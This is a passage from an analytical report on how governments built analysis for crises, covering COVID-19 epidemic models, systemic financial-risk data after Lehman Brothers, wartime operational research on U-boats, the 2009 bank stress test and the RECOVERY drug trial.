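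The dates suggest that missed cases did more to delay the lockdown than the wrong doubling time, which gets much of the blame. Advice began to change between 13 and 16 March, when advisers saw how many patients were already in hospital, even though the official estimate of the doubling time was still too long.

Surveillance then improved quickly. By May modellers had hospital records, death registrations, and surveys of infection and antibodies. SPI-M-O also began combining several teams' estimates statistically, as the Hub was doing in the United States. But a planning scenario that SAGE had adopted on 29 March underestimated the first wave's peak in weekly deaths, partly because it overestimated the effect of the restrictions of 16 March.

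### How a few days change the death toll

If infections double every T days until a lockdown, then fall at a rate that doesn't depend on when it starts, deaths are proportional to the number of people infected on the day it starts. Starting d days later multiplies deaths by 2^(d/T). With a doubling time of four days, a country that would have had 20,000 deaths has 40,000 if it locks down four days later and 80,000 if it locks down eight days later.

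| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in two weeks | Deaths avoided by acting a week earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 25 times | 80% |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 11 times | 70% |
| 5.5 days | 2.4 times | 5.8 times | 59% |
| 7 days | 2 times | 4 times | 50% |

Adding hospital beds is a weak substitute for acting early. A country that doubled its beds overnight in March 2020 would have gained three or four days, the time the epidemic took to double in size.

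A week's delay probably had a smaller effect than the 70% in the table, because Britain had brought in voluntary measures on 16 March and people were already seeing less of one another. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* estimates that if the lockdown had begun a week earlier, England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020, a 48% reduction in the first wave. The estimate comes from modelling by Ferguson's own team, whose advice the inquiry was examining, so it isn't independent. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the inquiry treated speculative modelling as historical fact.

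Critics are right to object to the wording of the claim that an earlier lockdown would have saved 23,000 lives. Nobody can observe what an earlier lockdown would have done, and the figure is far too exact for a calculation that has to assume how people would have behaved. But the direction of the effect does not depend on Imperial's model. Locking down earlier saves lives in any growing epidemic in which lockdown works, so a critic who thinks it would have saved few has to argue that infections were already about to fall.

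### The American model that fitted a curve

The model that American officials cited most often that spring came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington. IHME published it on 26 March 2020 to help hospitals plan for beds and ventilators. It did not simulate infection at all. It assumed that cumulative deaths would follow an S-shaped curve,

deaths by day t = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

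where p is the final death toll, β the day of the peak, α how steeply deaths rise, and erf a standard function that climbs smoothly from −1 to 1. IHME estimated these numbers for each American state, borrowing from places such as Wuhan where deaths had already peaked.

On IHME's curve, daily deaths fall after the peak exactly as fast as they rose before it, so half of all deaths come after the peak. If 30,000 people have died by then, the curve predicts only 30,000 more, even if states reopen bars. IHME assumed that states would adopt social distancing and keep it in place.

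White House officials drew on IHME's model at a briefing on 31 March, where they gave a range of 100,000 to 240,000 American deaths. IHME's first estimate was about 81,000 deaths over four months, with an interval of roughly 38,000 to 162,000. The actual toll of about 150,000 fell just inside that interval. IHME's April updates were less accurate, projecting about 60,000 deaths by early August, a total the country passed before the end of April.

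The statisticians Roman Marchant, Noelle Samia and their colleagues tested the daily forecasts of deaths in each US state from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) model. As many as 70% of next-day death counts fell outside the first version's 95% prediction intervals. The intervals of later versions contained more of the actual counts, but the statisticians suspected this was because IHME had widened them. The central forecasts did not improve. In early May, IHME switched to a model that represented transmission.

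IHME quickly produced state-by-state forecasts when few others did, and a hospital manager in Ohio could use them. But the White House was relying on prediction intervals that no one had checked, and a few weeks of daily comparisons with actual outcomes showed that the intervals were unreliable.

### Disputes over code and economics

Imperial released a tidied version of CovidSim's code that spring. Software engineers complained that the original was old and poorly documented, and that two runs with the same settings could give different results. Defenders answered that the simulation uses random draws anyway, so modellers average over several runs. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, later reran the code and got results close to those in the report.

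The better reply to criticism of CovidSim's code is that other models supported the same conclusion. Imperial later repeated the British analysis with a much simpler model, which divides the population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and got almost identical results. The London School's separate model gave similar ones, which a programming error in CovidSim could hardly explain. Agreement between models gives less protection against a wrong assumption they share, such as one about how far people would cut their contacts voluntarily. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues concede that SPI-M-O put less emphasis on making its work reproducible than on having several teams answer each question.

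The complaint about economics is harder to dismiss, because the epidemic models could rank policies by deaths and hospital patients but could not count lost jobs or missed schooling. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an official technical report on the pandemic, acknowledges this limit and leaves weighing those harms to other disciplines. Imperial built models that linked epidemics to economies only later, and largely for other countries. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 06 November 2023* (2023), counsel planned to ask a senior Treasury official about the department's own analysis and about an economic version of SAGE.

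An economic model might not have changed the decision to lock down in March. Hospitals were about to be overwhelmed, and many people would have stayed at home anyway. Swedes reduced their contacts almost as much as Danes did, with far fewer compulsory rules. The lack of an economic model probably mattered more afterwards, when governments had to decide how long to keep schools and shops closed. The inquiry found that when the four UK governments entered the lockdown, none of them had a strategy for leaving it.

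### Which components were missing

Most of these failures trace back to one of the components of decision-support capacity. Classifying them takes judgement, and some could go in two rows.

| What went wrong | Missing or weak component | When it improved |
|---|---|---|
| No systematic count of infections or hospital patients | Data access | First hospital data reached modellers on 16 March |
| No contract letting universities use case data | Legal authority | 5 March |
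| A handful of officials compiling the case lists | Trained people | Still short in mid-March |
| Advisers unwilling to rely on one team's death rate | Record of accuracy | Early March, after a second team's estimate |
| No stated aim for the modelling | Channel to decision makers | 13–15 March |
| Care homes absent from the models | Data access and methods | May |
| IHME's fixed curve and narrow intervals | Methods and record of accuracy | May, with a new model |
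| Economic costs outside the models | Methods | Not by May |

The staffing problem was at Public Health England, the agency that held the data. Ferguson sent some of his own people to help on 12 March, and they came back describing chaos. Hallett (2025), who chairs the Covid inquiry, points out in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second volume of its report on government decision-making, that the agency had outsourced research to universities and had an annual budget of £287 million. By comparison, the government allocated £37 billion to the test-and-trace service it set up during the pandemic. Modellers were less scarce, but smaller university teams could not move staff as quickly as Imperial, so early results had fewer independent checks. SAGE also had no systematic way to find the experts it needed. It recruited through existing contacts, from people who could get time off their usual jobs,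 according to the inquiry's summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

Modellers and ministers had a channel of communication, but it conveyed questions poorly. Ferguson never met or spoke to a minister during the pandemic. Civil servants turned ministers' questions into ones a model could answer, and the chief advisers reported the results back. At first the requests were for predictions of the future, which the models could not make. The inquiry also found that the lack of clearly stated objectives limited the value of SAGE's advice. This is consistent with what happened in early March, when modellers kept refining ways to flatten a peak that ministers later found unacceptable.

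The route became less clear in mid-March, when the government set up new ministerial committees. Until May, its chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, could not easily tell how scientific advice was reaching them. Links between the advisory groups were also patchy. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that his group at first had no links with the group of behavioural scientists.

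Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied heavily on SAGE in those months but were not all represented on it at the start. Wales's invitation went to an adviser whose job did not cover health, and no Welsh official attended until 11 February. In Northern Ireland, the health department's chief scientific adviser, Ian Young, was off sick from 12 February to 23 March. Ministers there had no group to interpret SAGE's work for them until Young set one up on 27 April, five weeks after the lockdown began.

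## Monitoring systemic financial risk before and after 2008

Systemic risk is the danger that trouble at some financial firms will spread until banks and markets can no longer provide the payments, loans and insurance that everyone else depends on. The failure of one savings bank is usually a local problem. It becomes systemic if lenders respond by pulling their money out of every bank that looks similar.

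In early March 2020 Britain's epidemic modellers had working models but no reliable count of infections. American financial regulators had a similar problem in September 2008, when they needed to know who would lose money if the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. *Fixing financial data to assess systemic risk* (Feldberg, 2020) lists what an analyst would have had to find out: who owed what to whom, what would oblige them to pay, and how likely many lenders were to want their money back at the same time.

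### Lehman Brothers in September 2008

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and estimates of how many subsidiaries it had still differ. Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, give 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries. *Resolution Authority*, a presentation by Lehman's bankruptcy lawyers, Weil, Gotshal & Manges, gives more than 6,000 in over 40 countries, of which fewer than 1,000 were active in the business.

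Sources give different counts of Lehman Brothers' derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). The Hoover Institution's *Lehman and "Orderly Liquidation"* (2012) reports 930,000 transactions. *Lehman Brothers' ADR Procedures for Resolving Its Derivative Contracts in Bankruptcy* (Olejnik, 2012) reports about 1.2 million, with some 6,500 counterparties (the firms on the other side).

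Lehman's counterparties often could not add up their exposure to it. Suppose a bank's records show $12 million due from "LBSF", $9 million from "Lehman Bros. Special Financing" and $15 million from "LBIE". The first two are the same company and the third is its London affiliate, so Lehman companies owe the bank $36 million, but a search for any one name finds at most $15 million. The Office of Financial Research's *Lessons from the Financial Crisis* (2017) reports that many firms did not realise they were exposed to Lehman through its subsidiaries.

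Lack of information also exaggerated some fears. Traders thought that about $400 billion of credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default, had been written on Lehman's debt. Many firms had both bought and sold this insurance, so most of it cancelled out. When the contracts came due in October, only about $5 billion changed hands.

Regulators knew little more than the market did about investment banks' derivatives. The banks published the number and total value of their contracts, but not the terms or the counterparties. *September 2008*, a chapter in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official American report on the crisis, describes a late attempt to learn more. In August 2008 Patrick Parkinson, a senior official at the Federal Reserve, told colleagues in New York that they could not make a sensible plan without more information. The New York officials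 had just asked Lehman for some, at a meeting that "caused a stir". They were reluctant to request the agreements that would identify its counterparties, fearing this would send a "huge negative signal". Parkinson drafted a formal letter to Lehman's chief executive in early September, but within about a week events had made it irrelevant.

Regulators could have asked safely only in quiet times, when the request would have looked routine. Lehman's managers similarly avoided planning for bankruptcy, partly because they believed that planning would bring it about. Fleming and Sarkar cite an estimate that the abrupt filing cost Lehman's estate as much as $75 billion, though they also note a view that its derivatives losses were much smaller.

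Regulators were divided by type of firm, but risks crossed between types. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised investment banks, the Federal Reserve supervised bank holding companies, and the states supervised insurers. The SEC focused mainly on Lehman's ready cash and the Federal Reserve on its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The insurer AIG, which the government rescued the day after Lehman failed, fit this system poorly. About two-fifths of its losses came from lending out securities that belonged to its insurance subsidiaries and investing the proceeds badly.

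Regulators did not act on some of the data they had about Lehman, so better data might not have saved it. In the spring and summer of 2008 they tested whether the four remaining large investment banks could survive a run, and Lehman and Merrill Lynch did worst. Anton Valukas, the lawyer who examined the bankruptcy for the court, told Congress that regulators knew in June that Lehman was counting risky securities as ready cash but "acquiesced", according to Courthouse News. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it.

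### What was built after the crisis

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The council brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators under the Treasury secretary, so that someone is responsible for risks that fall between agencies. By a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary, it can place a large non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It placed four companies, including AIG, under that supervision in 2013 and 2014, but none remained under it by the end of 2018. For most other problems, the council can only recommend action to the regulator in charge.

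The same law created the Office of Financial Research, inside the Treasury, to supply the council with data and analysis. The office does not regulate anyone, but it can write rules that require financial companies to report data, and it can subpoena data that it can't get through a company's regulator. It can also set standards for the data that other agencies collect. If an agency has not adopted a standard after three years, the office may collect the data itself. By the end of 2020 it had issued one data-reporting rule and no subpoenas.

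The office has done more to pull existing data together. It lists nearly 600 datasets that the council's members collect, and by 2020 it had signed more than 50 data-sharing agreements. One of its public "monitors" combines millions of records of money market funds' holdings, which outsiders previously had to assemble from separate monthly filings. Others cover hedge funds, short-term lending and large banks.

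Its most widely used product is probably the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), which it helped develop with regulators and companies in other countries. Each LEI is a 20-character code for one legal entity. A public database links the code to the entity's official name and address and, where the entity has reported them, its parent companies. In the example above, "LBSF" and "Lehman Bros. Special Financing" would have the same code, and the ownership records would connect that code to the London affiliate's.

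Lehman's failure persuaded the financial industry that it needed the legal entity identifier (LEI), a standard code for each firm, and G20 leaders backed the system. More than 500,000 entities had an LEI by January 2017 and 1.7 million by December 2020. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures and most swaps, required LEIs from the firms in its markets. Feldberg, who used to work at the Office of Financial Research, complained that other American regulators held back because they already had their own identifiers. When only some firms use LEIs, totals compiled with them are incomplete.

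Derivative reporting depends on these codes. American dealers must report each swap to a data repository, and regulators can then use a firm's LEI to add up its contracts. European Union rules require both sides to report, which helps regulators catch mistakes. Since early 2024, American rules have also required a standard code for the type of product, according to the Office of Financial Research. Before that, two dealers could describe the same kind of contract in different ways.

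Annual stress tests of the largest banks grew out of an emergency test in 2009. Each year the Federal Reserve publishes a hypothetical recession scenario with, for example, 10% unemployment and a one-third fall in house prices. Banks submit detailed data on their loans and securities, and the Federal Reserve uses its own models to project each bank's losses and income over nine quarters. If a bank's capital is projected to fall from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 8.5%, the 3.5-point drop becomes a buffer it must hold on top of the 4.5% minimum, before other surcharges. The test therefore has a direct consequence, unlike a council recommendation. But it covers only banks above a certain size and only the recession in that year's scenario.

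### SRISK, a warning from share prices

Outsiders can't see the data that banks give their supervisors, but they can see share prices. The economists Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle used them to design SRISK, an estimate of how much capital a firm would lack in a severe crisis:

SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × (1 − LRMES) × W

D is the firm's debt, W is the market value of its shares, and k is the share of its assets it should hold as capital. LRMES, or long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of its market value the firm would be expected to lose in a crisis.

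A hypothetical bank has $900 billion of debt, $60 billion of equity and a required capital ratio of 8%. Its equity is expected to fall by 50% in a crisis, to $30 billion, which would leave it with total assets of $930 billion. It would need capital of 8% of that, or $74.4 billion, so it would be $44.4 billion short. The formula gives the same answer, 72 − 0.92 × 30 = 44.4.

The expected fall in the firm's share price, LRMES, is estimated from how the shares usually move with the market. One common version defines the crisis as a 40% fall in the stock market over six months and sets LRMES = 1 − 0.6^β, where β measures how strongly the shares respond to the market. A β of about 1.36 gives the 50% used here. Adding the positive shortfalls of all firms gives an estimate of what it might cost to recapitalise the system.

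Brownlees and Engle applied the measure to pre-crisis data on large American financial firms. As early as the first quarter of 2005, it ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the largest contributors to systemic risk. By the end of September 2008, the government had taken over the first two, JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns in an emergency sale, and Lehman was bankrupt. The ranking is impressive, but they designed the measure after the crisis, when they already knew which firms had failed. A supervisor also could not have learned from the ranking whether the trouble would come in 2005 or 2008.

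In a less favourable test, Julien Idier, Gildas Lamé and Jean-Stéphane Mésonnier of the Banque de France examined 65 large American banks using marginal expected shortfall, the part of SRISK that comes from share prices. They found that ordinary balance-sheet figures, such as the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, better predicted which banks would lose most in the crisis. SRISK also includes debt, so the finding does not refute it, but suggests that much of its early warning may have come from the debt.

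Critics also object that SRISK mostly restates market prices. If the bank's equity falls from 60 to 40 and nothing else changes, its SRISK rises from 44.4 to 53.6, but anyone watching the share price already knew the bank was in trouble. And when investors are complacent, high prices make the shortfall look small. Sylvain Benoit and three other economists found that rankings by such measures closely followed simpler rankings by market risk or total debts. The objection is largely right. SRISK turns prices into an amount of missing capital, which a supervisor can compare across banks, but it can't reveal a danger that neither the share price nor the balance sheet reflects. It also can't be calculated for a private firm, which has no share price.

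### Three later shocks

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, investors rushed to sell US Treasury bonds, which they normally buy when they are frightened. According to Feldberg, officials could not tell who was selling or who had borrowed too much through repos. A repo is in effect a short-term loan in which the borrower hands over securities and promises to buy them back. Banks did not yet report their Treasury trades, and nobody collected data on repos agreed directly between two firms, without a clearing house standing between them to guarantee the trade.

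By early 2020, regulators could see part of the danger. Many hedge funds were running the "basis trade", buying Treasury bonds with borrowed money and selling futures contracts on them to profit from a small difference in price. The Office of Financial Research's *Hedge Funds' Cash Treasury Holdings Reach $2 Trillion* (2026) shows hedge funds' bets against Treasury futures at roughly $800 billion in early 2020. Regulators already published the data on those positions. Large funds also filed a confidential form with the SEC, which the office could read. Regulators knew that the trade was large, but they could not see in time which funds were selling or who had lent to them.

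The Federal Reserve stopped the panic by buying more than $1 trillion of Treasuries in about five weeks. It did not need to know who was selling, because it bought from the market as a whole. The missing data did more harm before the crisis, when regulators might have limited the borrowing, and afterwards, when they had to work out what had happened.

*The Surprising Stability of Hedge Fund Repo Haircuts*, a Federal Reserve note by Neamtu (2026), found that haircuts on hedge funds' repos stayed flat in March 2020, according to Knab's *Margin spiral myth* (2026). A haircut is the gap between the value of the collateral and the size of the loan. The finding counts against the popular explanation that lenders forced funds to sell bonds by demanding more collateral. If the haircut rises from 2% to 4%, a fund with $2 million of its own money can hold only $50 million of bonds instead of $100 million,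 and must sell the rest. The note used data from cleared repos only, so lenders in uncleared repos may have behaved differently.

Archegos was an investment firm that managed Bill Hwang's fortune. By March 2021 it had about $36 billion of capital and $160 billion of exposure to a few companies' shares, so a 22.5% fall in their price would have wiped out its capital. It held most of this exposure through swaps, in which a bank bought the shares and passed the gains and losses to Archegos, so the public saw only the bank's name. When the shares fell, Archegos could not pay, and its banks lost more than $10 billion.

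US regulators lacked much of the data they needed on Archegos. As a family office, it did not have to file the SEC's hedge fund form, and dealers did not have to report swaps on single companies' shares to a repository until November 2021, 11 years after Dodd-Frank. Each bank knew its own contracts with Archegos but not the total, and Archegos lied to some of them about its positions. In Europe, where reporting had started earlier, the securities regulator later traced the build-up of Archegos's positions in its own records.

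Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on Archegos, and its own review found that staff knew the client had broken its risk limits and let it continue. Better public data would probably not have helped Credit Suisse, though it would have helped more careful banks.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had put their deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Its published accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. They also showed that most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so its customers had good reason to run. The Federal Reserve had 31 open supervisory findings against the bank, about three times as many as for comparable banks.

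Regulators failed to act on data they held about Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023. The one important gap in their data was timeliness. Nobody outside the bank could watch its deposits leave by the hour, and the standard reports that banks file appear six weeks after the end of each quarter. The Federal Reserve's stress test would not have helped, because the severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed that interest rates would fall. The bank would not have faced the test until 2024 in any case, because regulators had relaxed the rules for banks of its size.

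More data would therefore have helped most with Archegos, somewhat with the Treasury market, and little with Silicon Valley Bank. This is partly because most of the new reporting was built to cover markets that bank examiners had never seen, whereas examiners had been visiting banks for more than a century before 2008.

### Repo and hedge fund data up to 2026

The gap in the repo data took 13 years to close. The Office of Financial Research pointed it out in 2012 and ran a voluntary pilot with the Federal Reserve in 2015. By 2019 the Office had lost more than a third of its staff and budget, and that year it began collecting data on cleared repos only, from the one company that clears them. According to the Office's *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Data*, it proposed a rule for uncleared trades in January 2023, adopted it in May 2024, and postponed a compliance date to the end of June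 2025. Even without the earlier decade of delay, it took two and a half years to get from the proposal to complete data.

The Office of Financial Research's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025) used the new data to estimate the whole market at $12.6 trillion a day in the third quarter of 2025, about $700 billion more than earlier estimates. Uncleared repos between two parties were the largest segment, at $5.0 trillion. The earlier estimates were only about 6% too low, so the main benefit of the new data is that officials can now see who lends to whom, at what rate and against which securities, including in trades with foreign firms.

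Daily data can also reveal behaviour that occasional reports miss. Lehman used Repo 105 to book some repos as sales, which made its debts look smaller at the end of a quarter. The SEC is now requiring firms to clear most Treasury repos. The Office of Financial Research's *Central Clearing in Treasury Repos Plateaued in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the cleared share at the largest global banks rose to 55% in December 2025 and then dropped back to 45%. Clearing can reduce the capital surcharge that regulators calculate from these banks' positions on 31 December. Clearing more for this reason is legal, and the office says only that it may explain the pattern, but an analyst with only year-end figures would have seen steady progress.

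Hedge funds owned about $2 trillion of Treasury bonds at the end of 2025, nearly three times as much as five years earlier. They are harder to follow because the SEC's form does not separate bonds from futures, so analysts have to estimate both the holdings and the trades behind them. In *Decomposing Hedge Funds' U.S. Treasury Exposures*, Monin (2026) picks out funds whose borrowing rises and falls with their Treasury positions. He estimates each fund's basis trade as the smallest of its Treasury bonds, its short position in Treasury futures and its net repo borrowing. A fund with $10 billion of bonds, $8 billion of short futures and $9 billion of borrowing counts as having an $8 billion basis trade, because the trade needs all three.

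By this method, the basis trade had reached about $830 billion in September 2025, roughly double its peak before the March 2020 crisis. Other recent estimates range from $350 billion to $1.5 trillion. Monin also estimates that hedge funds unwound about $60 billion of a related trade, between Treasuries and interest-rate swaps, when American tariff announcements disrupted the bond market in April 2025, and another $40 billion in May, but had rebuilt it by September. The 50 largest funds hold about 90% of hedge funds' Treasury positions, so in another panic officials could learn about most of these positions by contacting those funds.

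## Improvised analysis that worked

The Federal Reserve calmed the Treasury market in March 2020 without knowing who was selling, so a government can sometimes get through a crisis with poor analysis. In other crises, people built good analysis after the trouble had begun, as British scientists did against German submarines in the Second World War, American bank supervisors did in 2009, and British doctors did in the first months of COVID-19. These cases are strong evidence that capacity improvised during a crisis can work.

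### Depth charges that exploded too deep

In March 1941, eighteen months into the war, the physicist Patrick Blackett became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted submarines. That June he set up the command's operational research section, a group of scientists who used the records of past operations to improve future ones. The section never had more than about 25 members, according to the official history, the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963).

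E. J. Williams, another physicist, analysed the air attacks on U-boats (German submarines) up to August 1941. Only about 1% had definitely sunk the U-boat, and another 2.5% probably had. Aircraft dropped depth charges set to explode after a one-second delay or at a depth of 100 to 150 feet, although in about 40% of attacks the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Williams estimated that these U-boats were potentially about ten times as important to target as those submerged for longer, because the aircrew knew a U-boat's position less accurately with every second after it dived.

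The deep settings were useless against surfaced U-boats, which were the better targets. A 250-pound depth charge could destroy a U-boat only within about 15 to 20 feet. One that exploded 100 feet down could not destroy a U-boat less than 80 feet below the surface, and the keel of a surfaced U-boat was only about 15 feet down.

The charges therefore had to explode at a shallower depth, but the existing firing device could not work shallower than 100 feet. One that worked at 25 feet did not arrive until July 1942. Williams's section also pressed for a stronger explosive, because the volume in which a charge can kill grows with the cube of its lethal radius. A 20% longer radius gives about 1.7 times the volume. Charges with a better filling arrived in April 1942, after a delay while torpedoes and other weapons had priority for explosives.

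Lethal attacks rose from 2–3% of all attacks on visible U-boats in 1941 to about 40% in 1944. The scientists rightly claimed only part of the credit, because crews also got a good low-level bombsight in 1943, and the effects of the sight, the explosive, the depth setting and practice cannot be separated.

The idea predated Williams. A paper of December 1939 had pointed out that many U-boats were near the surface when attacked, and Coastal Command's own staff already knew that surfaced U-boats mattered most. Williams measured how often this happened, and his section worked in the headquarters that could press for new equipment. The earlier paper may have had little effect because its writers lacked that access, or because the war was only three months old.

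### Large convoys and small ones

By January 1942 Blackett was running operational research for the Royal Navy. Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys escorted by warships, and his team found that a convoy's losses hardly depended on its size. The navy had not asked about convoy size. A review published by the Naval Submarine League quotes Blackett's remark that operational research groups usually found the vital problems themselves.

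*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of a US Navy report on the war against submarines, has similar data for 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Escorts per convoy | Ships sunk per convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

If each convoy loses about one ship, 180 ships will lose about six when they cross in six convoys of 30, but about three when they cross in three convoys of 60. According to the chapter, studies of this kind included too few losses for their results to be unquestionably statistically significant.

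Blackett's team later found a geometrical explanation. A convoy with four times as many ships covers four times the area but has only twice the perimeter. If it also has four times the escorts, they stand twice as close together, so a U-boat is half as likely to slip through. Once inside, a U-boat could sink only a few ships, however many surrounded it. The American figures fit this limit on sinkings, but they can't be used to test the effect of closer escorts, because the larger convoys had hardly any more escorts.

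Large convoys kept ships in port longer. If a ship spent 10 days at sea and 15 in port when sailing in 30-ship convoys, but 20 days in port when sailing in 90-ship convoys, its round trip would take 30 days instead of 25, and it would deliver a sixth less cargo over the same period. According to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned military history website, the navy changed its orders in spring 1943 after weeks of argument.

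No one can say how many ships the change saved, because so much else improved at the same time. The Allies sank 42 U-boats in May 1943. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) attributes that victory to years of gradual improvement in escorts, weapons, sensors, training and air cover.

The advice to sail large convoys also depended on how the enemy fought. U-boat commanders preferred to slip inside a convoy and pick out single ships. If several U-boats had instead stayed about 8,000 yards away and fired at the whole mass of ships, a large convoy would have been a better target, and the U-boats would not have had to get past the escorts. In a simulation of one attack in November 1942, this tactic sank 1.81 ships per U-boat present, compared with 1.07 in the real battle. British naval analysts had considered the danger as early as September 1940, but the Germans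 never adopted the tactic.

### The bank stress test of 2009

By February 2009 the US government had been putting capital into banks for four months, and investors still feared that some of the largest were insolvent. Bank supervisors began the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program late that month and published its results on 7 May. It covered the 19 largest bank holding companies, which owned two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told reporters that more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists from three agencies had carried it out (Bernanke 2009, *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*).

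The supervisors wrote two scenarios for 2009 and 2010, one close to what forecasters expected and one more severe. They gave the banks ranges of likely loss rates for each type of loan. Each bank estimated its losses, and the supervisors compared the estimates across banks and adjusted them. Banks with large trading businesses also had to assume a repeat of the market falls of late 2008. The supervisors then assessed whether each bank would still have enough capital at the end of 2010, including common equity of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets.

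A hypothetical bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $50 billion of common equity. In the severe scenario it loses $70 billion, of which its earnings and existing reserves absorb $45 billion. The other $25 billion reduces its equity to $25 billion, or 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets. It needs $40 billion, so it must raise $15 billion.

*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) projected that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion in the severe scenario. Ten of them were short of capital by a total of about $75 billion, nearly half of it at Bank of America. The shortfall would have been $185 billion if banks had not earned or arranged new capital since the end of 2008. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that by November the ten had increased their common equity by more than $77 billion. Only GMAC, a car-loan company, still needed the Treasury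 to fill its gap.

The Federal Reserve believes that publishing the test results helped to raise public confidence, but it was judging its own work. The timing also casts some doubt on its claim, because American share prices had hit bottom on 9 March, two months before the results came out. On 18 March the Federal Reserve announced more than $1 trillion of additional bond purchases, and the Treasury had promised to supply capital to any of the 19 banks that could not raise it privately, so investors might have regained confidence even if the test had been worthless.

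But public money alone had not restored confidence. Citigroup had already received $45 billion from the government when its shares briefly fell below $1 in early March. Investors could not tell how much capital the banks still lacked, or which banks lacked it, until the test gave them a figure for each bank. The test also depended on public money, because naming ten weak banks without promising to support them might have started a run. Most plausibly, the money and the test made each other more effective, but one episode can't show how much each contributed.

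The projections can be partly checked. The severe scenario assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, and the actual averages were 9.3% and 9.6%. Unemployment in 2009 was higher than the scenario assumed, so the supervisors' warning was hardly extreme, although some bankers thought it was. The annual tests that followed turned this emergency exercise into standing capacity.

### The RECOVERY trial

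In March 2020 doctors had no proven drug for COVID-19, and many prescribed whatever seemed promising. The University of Oxford organised RECOVERY, a trial in British hospitals. According to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, it began recruiting patients nine days after its organisers submitted the protocol, which sets out a trial's design. The first patient joined on 19 March, four days before the national lockdown.

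The design was simple enough for overworked staff. Doctors could enrol almost any patient in hospital with suspected or confirmed COVID-19, and a computer randomly assigned the patient to usual care, either alone or with one of several drugs. Random assignment made the groups alike on average, so a large difference in deaths between them would probably be due to the drug. Doctors and patients knew who was receiving what, which might have biased judgements about symptoms but could hardly bias a count of deaths within 28 days.

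The organisers could drop a drug or add another without starting a new trial. An early version of the protocol included interferon beta, and a later one replaced it with azithromycin, as *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* describes.

By 8 June, 11,303 patients at 176 hospital organisations had joined. The comparison for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, included 2,104 patients assigned 6 mg a day for up to ten days and 4,321 assigned usual care alone. These are the shares of each group who died within 28 days.

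| Patients' condition on joining | Dexamethasone | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Receiving oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Receiving neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Among ventilated patients, dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight treated. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have been harmed. Giving the drug to everyone or to no one would therefore have been wrong for some patients.

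The size of the trial made these answers possible. The overall difference was 2.8 percentage points, and with this many patients chance would typically shift it by about 1.1 points. With a tenth as many patients, the typical shift would be about 3.6 points, more than the effect of the drug.

Oxford announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined the trial. Eleven days earlier it had announced that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors were using widely, did not help, as *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* recounts. Both results came too late for the first wave, since daily deaths in Britain had peaked in April. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* (2025) argues that spending more to recruit patients faster can be worth the money. The organisers used the same hospitals and procedures to test convalescent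 plasma, the antibody-rich part of recovered patients' blood.

### What each team already had

None of the three teams started from nothing. Some of these entries are matters of judgement.

| Component | Anti-submarine research | Stress test | RECOVERY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Existing reports of attacks and convoys | Existing supervisory records, plus new data from the banks | Existing hospital records, plus a short new form |
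| Methods | Ordinary statistics, newly applied to air attacks | Existing ways to estimate loan losses; common scenarios were new | Randomised trials were decades old; the protocol was new |
| Trained people | Experienced scientists in a new section | Existing bank examiners and economists | Existing doctors, nurses and trial staff |
| Record of accuracy | None for the new section | None | None for the trial; a long one for the method |
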